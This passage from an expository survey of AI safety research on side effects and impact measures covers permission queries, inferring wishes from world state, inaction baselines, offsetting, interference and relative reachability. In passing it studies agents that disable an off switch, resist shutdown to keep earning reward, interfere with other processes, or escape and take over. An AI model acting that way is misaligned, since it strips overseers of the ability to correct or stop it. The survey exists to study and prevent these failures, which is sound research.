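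The robot may still have more features to ask about than the user is willing to answer questions on. Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask the user one question about at most *k* features. For each possible question, the robot finds the set of permissions under which that question would do worst compared with the best question it could have asked. The difference in value between the resulting plans is the question's maximum regret, and the robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

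For example, suppose there is only one box and the robot may ask about two features. Crossing the carpet earns 46 points, moving the box and opening the door earns 44, opening the door and walking around the box earns 40, and a long route that changes nothing earns 30.

| Question about | Worst case | Points with this question | Points with the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User minds only the carpet | 40 | 44 | 4 |
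| Carpet and box | User minds only the carpet | 30 | 44 | 14 |
| Box and door | User minds everything but the carpet | 30 | 46 | 16 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. The second question does so badly because permission to move the box would be useless without permission to open the door. The method does not require the robot to guess how likely each answer is, which is convenient but can waste questions. If the carpet is white and the owner is almost certain to say no, the robot will still use half its question to ask about the carpet.

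Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and at least one path that avoided them all. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the best from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. A greedy method, which builds the question by repeatedly adding the features that seem most useful, did about as well for short questions but fell behind for longer ones. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of the ten features that mattered. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well. The trials only simulated the choice of question, so they are no evidence of how well real users would answer.

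The trials also assumed that the robot always had a safe plan to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop this assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, trying to ask as few questions as possible.

Suppose there are two routes. Both change feature 1, but one also changes feature 2 and the other also changes feature 3. The robot assigns a 50% chance to feature 1 being free and a 60% chance to each of the others. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a single "no" rules out both routes. If the robot instead picks the route most likely to be permitted and asks first about the feature on it most likely to be free, it starts with feature 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. The algorithm uses the way routes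 share features to look for questions that bring it closer to a safe plan or to a proof that there is none.

Both methods assume that the robot's description of the world contains the features the user cares about, and the second paper explicitly assumes that the user understands that description. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot whose model of its task does not include the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so it may dirty the rug without asking first. One proposed remedy is for the robot to learn from the user's feedback, but that requires the user to notice the damage.

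Users may also tire of the questions, and the same problem now arises with AI agents' confirmation prompts. Zhang and colleagues initially treat every feature as independent, so a user who has let the robot move one box has to give permission again for the next. They suggest grouping the boxes if the robot knows that the same answer applies to all of them.

### Reading wishes from the state of the world

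A robot may be able to learn some of this without asking. Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so they have already arranged it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice has been crossing a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is still intact when the robot arrives. She asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase.

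Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice cares about the vase and that she doesn't. If she doesn't care, she takes the shortest path and breaks the vase on 5% of her crossings. If she does care, she breaks it on 0.1% of them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she cares, given that the vase has survived:

| Crossings so far | Chance of survival if she doesn't care | Chance of survival if she cares | Probability that she cares |
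|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 99% |

An intact vase is strong evidence that people care about it only if the room is busy and the vase is in the way. A vase in a corner would survive a hundred crossings whether or not Alice cared about it. Similarly, a carpet that never shows footprints would look pristine even if people walked on it. If the carpet does show footprints, a pristine one suggests that people have been walking around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives this as a case where the robot can reasonably infer that it should keep off too.

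Shah and colleagues turn the argument into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights, *θ*, are what it wants to find. It also assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between options of similar value but nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest. For any given weights, it can then calculate how likely Alice was to produce each possible history of the last *T* steps. Adding up all the histories that end in the state the robot observes, *s*₀, gives

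*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(history | *θ*)

The algorithm starts with a guess at *θ* and repeatedly adjusts it to make *s*₀ more probable. Histories in which Alice ignored the vase but happened to miss it every time contribute little, so the weight on broken vases becomes negative.

A robot that followed only these inferred wishes would probably do nothing, because it would conclude that the room is already close to ideal. Shah and colleagues therefore add the task:

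*θ*(final) = *θ*(Alice) + *λ* · *θ*(task)

Here *λ* multiplies the task reward rather than a penalty, so a larger *λ* makes the robot less careful.

They compared the method with three others: following the task reward alone, penalising any difference from the starting features, and penalising the loss of states that the robot could otherwise have reached. They tuned *λ* for each method that used it.

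| Test | Task reward only | Penalty on any difference | Penalty on lost states | Inferred wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task mentions this | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
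| Train needs a battery, and the task omits this | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never passed | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that penalises any difference deliberately breaks the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The apple and battery tests show the main advantage of inferring wishes over a general penalty on change, which can only discourage the robot from helping. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice wants apples picked, and a running train with one battery missing suggests that she wants it kept running.

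The inferred wishes were sometimes wrong. In the battery test, the robot also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because she would act in nearly the same way whether she wanted to get rid of a battery or run the train. Shah and colleagues also doubt that inferring tasks is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

In the last test, a vase is on the robot's route but was nowhere near Alice's. Its survival is no evidence that she cares about it, so the robot breaks it. The robot spares the vase if it does not know where Alice started and considers every possibility, because some starting points would have taken her past the vase. This is a lucky effect of uncertainty and would not protect an object that no plausible route passes.

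The results also depend on *T*, which is how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If *T* is too short, the robot learns little, just as one crossing revealed little about the vase. If *T* is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone but underestimates what Alice wants done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it infers that she is indifferent to apples.

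A more basic limitation is that the algorithm does not detect things that people value but did not bring about. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there despite their actions, so the algorithm would not infer that anybody wants it. Shah and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant for household robots but think it may matter for more capable systems.

The algorithm also requires hand-written features and an exact model of how the world works. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned components, including a model that simulates human actions backwards in time. Their algorithm could take a single state of a simulated body in the physics simulator MuJoCo and reproduce the skill that had led to it. This goes well beyond small grids, but it is easier to check whether an algorithm has copied a skill than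 whether it has learned everything that people would want left alone.

### Other agents' goals

Another approach is to protect people's ability to get what they want rather than particular objects. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) add to the agent's reward what it expects others to gain or lose, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one test, two agents need the same key to finish. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second cannot finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. Above 1, it lets the other agent go first. In another test, a high coefficient for one agent's garden makes the robot give up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer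 route. The method needs an estimate of what everyone values, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic one. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so a coefficient that looks fair may be unfair.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines concern for others with a penalty for side effects. In its grid worlds, a person may be trapped in a water vat, and the agent has to smash the vat to free them. In one layout, an agent with only the side-effect penalty rescued the person in 0.3% of its final training episodes. An agent that also had concern for others did so in 99.8%, and in the same layout with nobody trapped it left 99% of the vats intact. However, the agent learns what being trapped is like by getting trapped itself, so this empathy may not extend to people whose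 needs differ from the agent's own.

### Changes nobody has listed

Suppose a cleaning robot plans to use a new solvent that will slowly dissolve the glue in a building's window frames. The robot knows this, but its designers never thought about glue, so they wrote no condition to protect it. The glue has lasted for decades only because nobody had the solvent before, so its survival is no evidence that anyone cares about it. A robot that infers people's wishes from the state of the building would therefore use the solvent. A considerate robot would also use it if its estimate of the residents' goals did not include keeping the windows in place.

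Zhang and colleagues' robot would avoid changing the glue, because nobody has given it permission to. But if its model is detailed enough to include glue, it will also include dust on the shelves, wear on the floor and the temperature of each room. Almost any way of cleaning the building changes some of these, so the robot would have to ask the residents about a long list of things they have never thought about, or leave the building dirty.

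An impact measure would need to count losing the windows as a large change and moving dust as a small one, without anyone having mentioned either. Lindner and colleagues think that penalising large changes roughly approximates what people want for surroundings they have already arranged. Researchers disagree about whether any such measure can do entirely without human values. Even a rough measure needs a reference point, because the dust would have moved and the glue would have aged a little without the robot.

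## What the world is compared with

After an agent acts, an impact measure compares the world with a *baseline*. Researchers have mostly used three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken all its actions except the last. Krakovna and colleagues write these as *s*₀, *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾ and *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, where the raised number is the step at which the agent stops acting.

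In a room where only the robot moves things, the starting state is the same baseline as the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing since the start. The two differ as soon as something else moves. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break at step 3. The robot lifts the vase off at step 1 and then does nothing.

| Step | What happens | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
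|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot lifts the vase off | Vase at the start of the belt | Vase further along the belt | Vase further along the belt |
| 2 | The robot waits | Vase at the start of the belt | Vase near the end of the belt | Vase off the belt |
| 3 onwards | The robot waits | Vase at the start of the belt | Vase broken | Vase off the belt |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that each baseline implies a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that people had already arranged the world to suit them when the agent arrived. A designer who uses inaction since the start assumes that processes already under way will arrange it. A designer who uses stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

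### The starting state

The starting state works well as a baseline if the agent is the only source of change. Weld and Etzioni assumed such a world and used this baseline in their planner's dont-disturb test. In a world with other sources of change, it penalises the agent for changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

A penalty that the agent cannot affect would do no harm, because it lowers the score of every plan equally. But when the agent can prevent a change that it did not cause, it may do so because the change would count as deviation. This is called *interference*. In tests by Shah and colleagues, for example, a robot broke a moving toy train to keep it in place.

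In the revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a grid world modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and if it reaches the end, a hungry diner eats the food. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses nothing for moving. It can get there without touching the food, or step into the dish's square and knock the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

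The agents were tabular Q-learners. They trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000 and not at all during the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled a hidden performance score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

Each baseline was combined with three deviation measures. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* measures how much harder it is to reach other states from the current state than from the baseline state. *Attainable utility* measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals.

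With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, because it usually left the food alone. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0. The agent takes the diner's sushi off the belt because, once the diner has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists.

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline did not cause interference, but only because no action could restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the choice of route. All three measures did nearly perfectly with either inaction baseline, because the diner eats the sushi in those baselines too.

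Because the two routes are equally long, even a tiny penalty can decide between them. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the one with the best hidden score, a score that a designer outside a test would not know. The interference therefore appeared even at the most favourable weight, but this experiment does not show how long a detour an agent would make to take the food.

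In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used a sushi world where the agent had to take a longer route to interfere. The agent received a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, it interfered once per episode on average. With a baseline of doing nothing, the bonus left out tasks that would have become impossible without any action, and the agent never interfered. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

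The 2020 paper also defines interference formally. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is set to zero and only the bonus remains. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their bonus with an inaction baseline never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment, where the outcome of every action is certain.

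Random events make the comparison harder. If a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase on all the others. It therefore needs to know which case it is in, and an average over both is not enough. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

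### Inaction since the start

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an inaction baseline in which the AI system is never switched on. Krakovna and colleagues instead define inaction as the system taking the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ slightly, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present. For example, a robot standing idle in a corridor still blocks the way.

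Either definition removes the agent's reason to take the diner's sushi but gives it a reason for *offsetting*, which means undoing the results of its own action to return to the baseline. Turner and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for rescuing items that someone has thrown away by mistake. It might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away again.

The conveyor belt example shows why. Suppose that in a 20-step episode, the robot earns 50 points for lifting the vase off and loses one point for each step on which the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline. If the robot lifts the vase off at step 1 and leaves it there, the vase differs from the baseline on all 20 steps, and the robot scores 50 − 20 = 30. If it puts the vase back at step 2 and the vase breaks at step 5, the vase differs on only four steps, and the robot scores 50 − 4 = 46.

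Krakovna and colleagues tested this in their Vase world, which has a belt, a reward of 50 and an episode of 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Every penalty with the starting-state baseline did well because the vase was whole at the start. Every penalty with stepwise inaction also did well. With inaction since the start, the result depended on the deviation measure. Undiscounted measures count a loss only when the agent can never reach something again, while discounted measures also count a loss when something takes longer to reach. Some measures count gains as deviation too.

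| Deviation measure | Counts delays | Counts gains | With inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | yes | – | puts the vase back |
| Unreachability | no | – | leaves it off |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes or no | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | no | yes | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | no | no | leaves it off |
| Attainable utility | yes | yes | puts the vase back |
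| Attainable utility | yes | no | leaves it off some of the time |

The two measures that reliably avoid offsetting don't penalise lifting the vase off the belt, because this is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues were surprised by the mixed result for attainable utility and think the learning process probably did not converge. They did not test an undiscounted version of attainable utility because of similar problems.

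This solution is not available when the task itself makes a lasting change. If an agent cures cancer, fewer people die each year than would have died without the cure. If the agent counts this difference as deviation, it might then kill enough people to keep the world's death rate constant.

The agent also has to simulate how the world would have developed without it over the whole time it has been running. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that errors build up in this simulation until the comparison is useless. They consider this a bigger problem for this method than for methods that start simulating from the last step.

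Schimpf and Fluri also describe how the 2020 bonus for future tasks could fail altogether. Suppose that if the agent did nothing, somebody would eventually build a second AI system that destroys the Earth. The agent may have prevented this in reality, but the disaster still happens in its simulation of doing nothing. Hardly any future task is achievable there, so the bonus falls to zero whatever the agent does, and the agent goes back to maximising its task reward without any safeguard. They present this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments.

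Any measure that counts only losses relative to this baseline has a milder version of the same fault. Once the vase on the belt would have broken anyway, the robot incurs no penalty for smashing the vase it rescued.

### Stepwise inaction

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove offsetting. At every step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing is never penalised. With the same one-point penalty, the robot loses one point, once, for lifting the vase off the belt. It scores 49 if it leaves the vase off and 48 if it puts the vase back, because that is another change.

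Stepwise inaction is also a convenient baseline for learning, because an agent can compute it from the previous state alone. To compute a baseline of inaction since the start, the agent has to know how many steps have passed. Tong and colleagues chose stepwise inaction in 2025 because it avoids penalising the agent repeatedly for one action.

But the score of 48 also reflects a weakness: the robot lost one point for putting the vase on the belt and none when the vase broke three steps later. By then, the vase would have broken even if the robot had done nothing, so the baseline included the broken vase. Similarly, an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building is not penalised when the vase hits the ground.

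The usual fix is to compare two *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on. One starts from the state after the agent's action, and the other from the state in which it did nothing instead. If the action was to put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second.

Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all future steps. For unreachability, the penalty comes to

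(1 − *γ*) · Σ *γ*ᵏ · *d*(*k*)

where *d*(*k*) is the deviation between the two rollouts after *k* further steps. The factor in front makes the weights add up to 1. For the other two measures, the researchers average the values along each rollout first and then compare the averages.

If *d* counts only breakage, it is 0 while the vase is whole and 1 once it has broken. If the vase breaks after two steps, the sum is *γ*². With *γ* = 0.99, the robot receives 0.98 of the full penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. If the vase took 100 steps to break, the robot would receive only 0.37 of it.

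Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single future step instead. This is simpler to compute but misses effects that occur later.

They also show how badly an agent can go wrong without rollouts. In their example, the agent will shut down unless it disables an off switch within its first two steps, and the penalty measures changes in how well it could pursue the goal of staying on. If the agent idles for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change little and the penalty is only 1. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − *γ*), or 250 at the *γ* of 0.996 used in their experiments. The version of their agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch.

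In these rollouts, the agent takes one action and then does nothing forever, which can make a safe action look harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. It cannot plan its landing in such a rollout, so a safe jump may look like a fall. They suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next, for example by following its current policy.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

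Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stops acting at any point, the car crashes. An agent with the stepwise inaction baseline is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start can help here, because a car that never left the garage would still be clean. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, in which case doing nothing from the start also means crashing.

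Following the road would be a better baseline for driving, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Experts could design a safe policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and sometimes infeasible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone can use impact measures for continuous control tasks.

They think a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) disagree, and intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not it is good, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the side-effects literature as using the baseline to measure impact and not to judge performance.

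This reply is convincing when the agent is a bystander. If a stranger dies while a cleaning robot is switched off, the death is not a side effect of the robot. The reply is much less convincing when someone has put the agent in control of a car, because if the agent lets go of the wheel and the car crashes as a result, it is hard to deny that the agent caused the crash.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) takes the same position as the 2020 paper. Vika is Krakovna's username on the forum LessWrong. When a commenter asked whether an impact measure should also judge if the default is good, Vika replied that this would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

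Another commenter suggested training a simple policy that behaves normally and using it in place of the no-op. For a car, normal behaviour would presumably mean staying on the road. Another option discussed was comparing each outcome with the current state of the world. But a running agent would then count being switched off as a large change, so it would have a strong reason to avoid shutdown.

Inaction is also a poor reference in chaotic surroundings, where small disturbances grow quickly. A robot may alter next month's weather just by moving. Lindner and colleagues warn that nearly every action then counts as a huge deviation from inaction, so the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty weight enough to let it act, it may cause real damage that the measure cannot distinguish from a change in the weather.

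To fix this, they suggested comparing probabilities instead of two exact courses of events, building on an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein. If the chance of a storm next month is the same with and without the robot, the robot has had no measurable impact on storms, even though the actual weather will differ. They knew of no impact measure that compared probabilities in this way.

### Offsetting that people want

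Stepwise inaction removes offsetting altogether, but some offsetting is useful. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollouts predict this, so the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

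In a more alarming example from Vika, an agent accelerates a car along a straight road, and the car will keep going at the same speed if the agent then does nothing. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, but afterwards hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent would probably be penalised for stopping. Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time.

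If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing since the start, the vase is whole and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to close the door and stop the car. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to this baseline and using the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. They would reward the agent in every state where the task remains complete, not just when it is completed.

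In the conveyor-belt example, suppose the robot earns 3 points for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of the single reward of 50. Leaving the vase off the belt earns 60 points and loses 20, for a total of 40. Putting it back earns 12 and loses 4, for a total of 8, so the robot now leaves the vase off.

Lindner and colleagues make three objections. First, the state after the task may have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore those effects. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion. A recommender system, for example, earns its reward a little at a time. Third, an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. In the example, every further step earns the robot 2 points, so it would lose points by shutting down early.

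In the death-rate example, rewarding the agent for every day that cancer stays cured would not stop it from raising deaths from other causes. The designer would also have to reward the lower death rate and every other consequence that people wanted from the cure. Lindner and colleagues consider this impossible for all but simple tasks.

For tasks that reward the agent only occasionally, Vika suggests instead restarting the inaction baseline from the agent's current state after each reward. Once the robot has earned its 50 points for rescuing the vase, the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline, and the robot has no reason to break it. Before the reward arrives, the agent still has an incentive to close doors behind it. The method also needs rollouts at every restart and at the end of the episode, because otherwise the agent could set up a delayed effect just before a restart without being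 penalised for it.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram that shows which events cause which others. The agent could not interfere with anything that follows from the goal, but it could offset everything else. Fewer deaths follow from the cure, so the agent would have to leave the death rate alone. The open door does not follow from being at the shop, so the agent could close it. The proposal requires a reliable causal graph and a task with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave extending it to other tasks as an open problem.

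Even with a perfect graph, a completed task may have unwelcome consequences. Suppose someone tells an agent to paint every car pink, and the paint slowly washes off into the rivers. The pollution is a consequence of the cars being painted, just as drivers noticing the new colour is, so the agent would not be allowed to clean it up. Lindner and colleagues leave the distinction between good and bad changes to the deviation measure.

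## Measuring lost options by reachability

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, the agent still needs a way to measure distance from it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) explains why physical distance is a poor choice. Whatever an AI does changes where particles end up, and these changes grow with time. It hardly matters if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but it matters a great deal if the AI takes over the world.

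### A world in which the AI was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact, and *μ* is the penalty weight. The task score has an upper limit, which the AI is meant to be able to get close to without much difficulty. *R* has no upper limit, so a big enough impact always outweighs the task.

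Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* is the event that it does not. *R* measures how much the likely future given *X* differs from the likely future given ¬*X*. The AI also sits in a sealed box, so that people outside cannot tell whether it is on and therefore cannot react to its existence.

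Comparing likely futures avoids penalising the AI for pure accidents. Suppose it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election, and the voter's change of mood decides the result. Armstrong and Levinstein do not count this as a high impact, because many other small things could have swung the election.

They suggest several ways to measure the difference between the two futures, none of which they tested. One is to describe the world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of every combination of values, *V*, and the penalty is the largest difference it finds:

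*R* = max over *V* of |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)|

Nobody has to measure the variables or care about them. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list must leave out anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption.

A rough calculation suggests that this formula is insensitive. Suppose there are 20 independent variables, each with two equally likely values when the AI is off. They have about a million equally likely combinations. If the AI permanently fixes one variable, half the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. No probability changes by more than about one in a million, so *R* is only about one in a million. Even if the AI fixes ten variables, *R* is only about one in a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula could also work, and one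 that added up all the differences would detect the change.

Another proposal uses a large collection of utility functions and checks whether knowing that the AI is on changes the expected value of any of them. A third is based on detectability: if no record remains of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the measure could be the share of all the data about the world in 50 years' time that an ideal observer would need to detect that the AI had been on. Armstrong and Levinstein use this share as *R*, but a larger share means a smaller impact, so a penalty would have to fall as the share rises.

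The last proposal compares only the general shape of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many possible futures, whereas an AI that optimises the world concentrates it on a few. However, the AI might find a distribution that looks similar but is concentrated on outcomes that serve its goal.

### Two low-impact systems and an asteroid

An AI that avoids all large effects would also avoid large benefits. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and somebody asked a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it, the AI would refuse, because saving the Earth would have an enormous impact.

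Armstrong and Levinstein get around this with two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice is tasked with providing the correct *x*-coordinate for the laser, and Bob the *y*-coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no *y*-coordinate, so providing the correct *x*-coordinate has almost no impact, and Alice provides it. Bob likewise cares only about worlds in which Alice is off, so he provides the correct *y*-coordinate. In fact both are almost certainly on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

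If Alice escaped or hid something dangerous in its answer, this would change the world even with Bob switched off, so Alice's penalty would discourage it. But neither AI's penalty covers the combined effect of two correct coordinates. If the deflected asteroid hit the Moon, for example, neither penalty would count that as impact. The designers therefore have to know in advance that they want the combined effect.

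The two AIs must also not find out about each other. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the AIs' behaviour would become undefined if they were mobile robots, because each would see the other working while having to act as if it were off. They consider letting each AI learn general concepts of low impact from the worlds in which the other is off, and then apply them everywhere. But "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" also counts as low impact in the worlds where Bob is off, and they found no easy way to rule out such artificial concepts.

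### Reachability

On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna credited Armstrong and Levinstein with introducing the comparison with inaction. But Krakovna had objected in 2018 that a simple distance from the default outcome is symmetric, so it penalises an agent equally for breaking a vase that would have survived and for saving one that would have broken. Reachability is asymmetric because a whole vase can become a broken one but not the reverse.

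Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x* ; *y*) = max over *π* of E[*γ*ᵣ^*N*(*x* ; *y*)]

This *R* is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* under policy *π*, and *γ*ᵣ is a discount factor. The agent uses the policy that gives the highest value. If *y* is ten steps away and *γ*ᵣ is 0.99, the reachability is about 0.90. It is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if the agent can never get there. With *γ*ᵣ = 1, delays do not matter, and reachability is the probability of ever getting to *y*.

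In these terms, the unreachability of the baseline state *s*′ₜ from the current state *s*ₜ is

*d*(*s*ₜ ; *s*′ₜ) = 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ ; *s*′ₜ)

If a robot moves a chair and would need ten steps to put everything back, its penalty is about 0.10. If it breaks a vase, its penalty is 1, the maximum, so it can then break anything else without increasing the penalty. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". It is a serious problem for tasks that require an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that a cooking agent rewarded for reversibility does equally badly whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire.

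Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach, not just the baseline:

*d*(*s*ₜ ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ ; *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *s*, and |*S*| is the number of states. For each state, the agent calculates how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. States that are easier to reach from the current state count as zero.

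The 2018 paper uses an example with two vases to show why the comparison has to be made state by state. Suppose the agent has broken vase 1, while in the baseline vase 2 is broken instead. Two of the four possible states are reachable in either case, so counting reachable states would show no change. But the agent can no longer reach the state in which only vase 2 is broken, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same objection to penalising a loss of *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent could lose one option and gain another while its empowerment stayed the same.

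### One vase or a hundred

Krakovna and colleagues work out the penalty only for two vases, but their definition makes it easy to extend the arithmetic to *n*. Suppose the agent can break each vase separately, nobody can repair any of them, and *γ*ᵣ is 1. Leaving out the agent's position, there are 2ⁿ states. In the baseline all the vases are whole, so the agent can reach every state. Once it has broken *k* vases, it can reach only the states in which those *k* are broken. The other *n* − *k* can still be whole or broken, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states. The penalty is the share of states it has lost:

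1 − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 100 | 1 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

Relative reachability penalises breaking two vases clearly more than breaking one, but it penalises breaking a hundred barely more than breaking fifty. Suppose an agent has already broken fifty vases and can spare another fifty by taking one extra step, which loses it one point. It would take that step only if the penalty weight were more than a quadrillion. With that weight, the penalty for breaking the first vase would be over 500 trillion points, and no ordinary task would justify breaking even an egg. Krakovna and colleagues criticised unreachability for penalising one broken vase as much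 as a hundred, but their own measure solves this problem only for small amounts of damage.

The penalty shrinks because the formula divides by the total number of states, including those the agent can no longer reach. With a stepwise inaction baseline, dividing instead by the number of states still reachable from the baseline would make the penalty 0.5 for every vase.

### The box in the corner

The box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests whether a measure can distinguish between two irreversible changes. Every route to the goal makes the starting state unreachable, but only the shortest leaves the box stuck in a corner. On the longer route, the agent can push the box back, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore both its own position and the box's.

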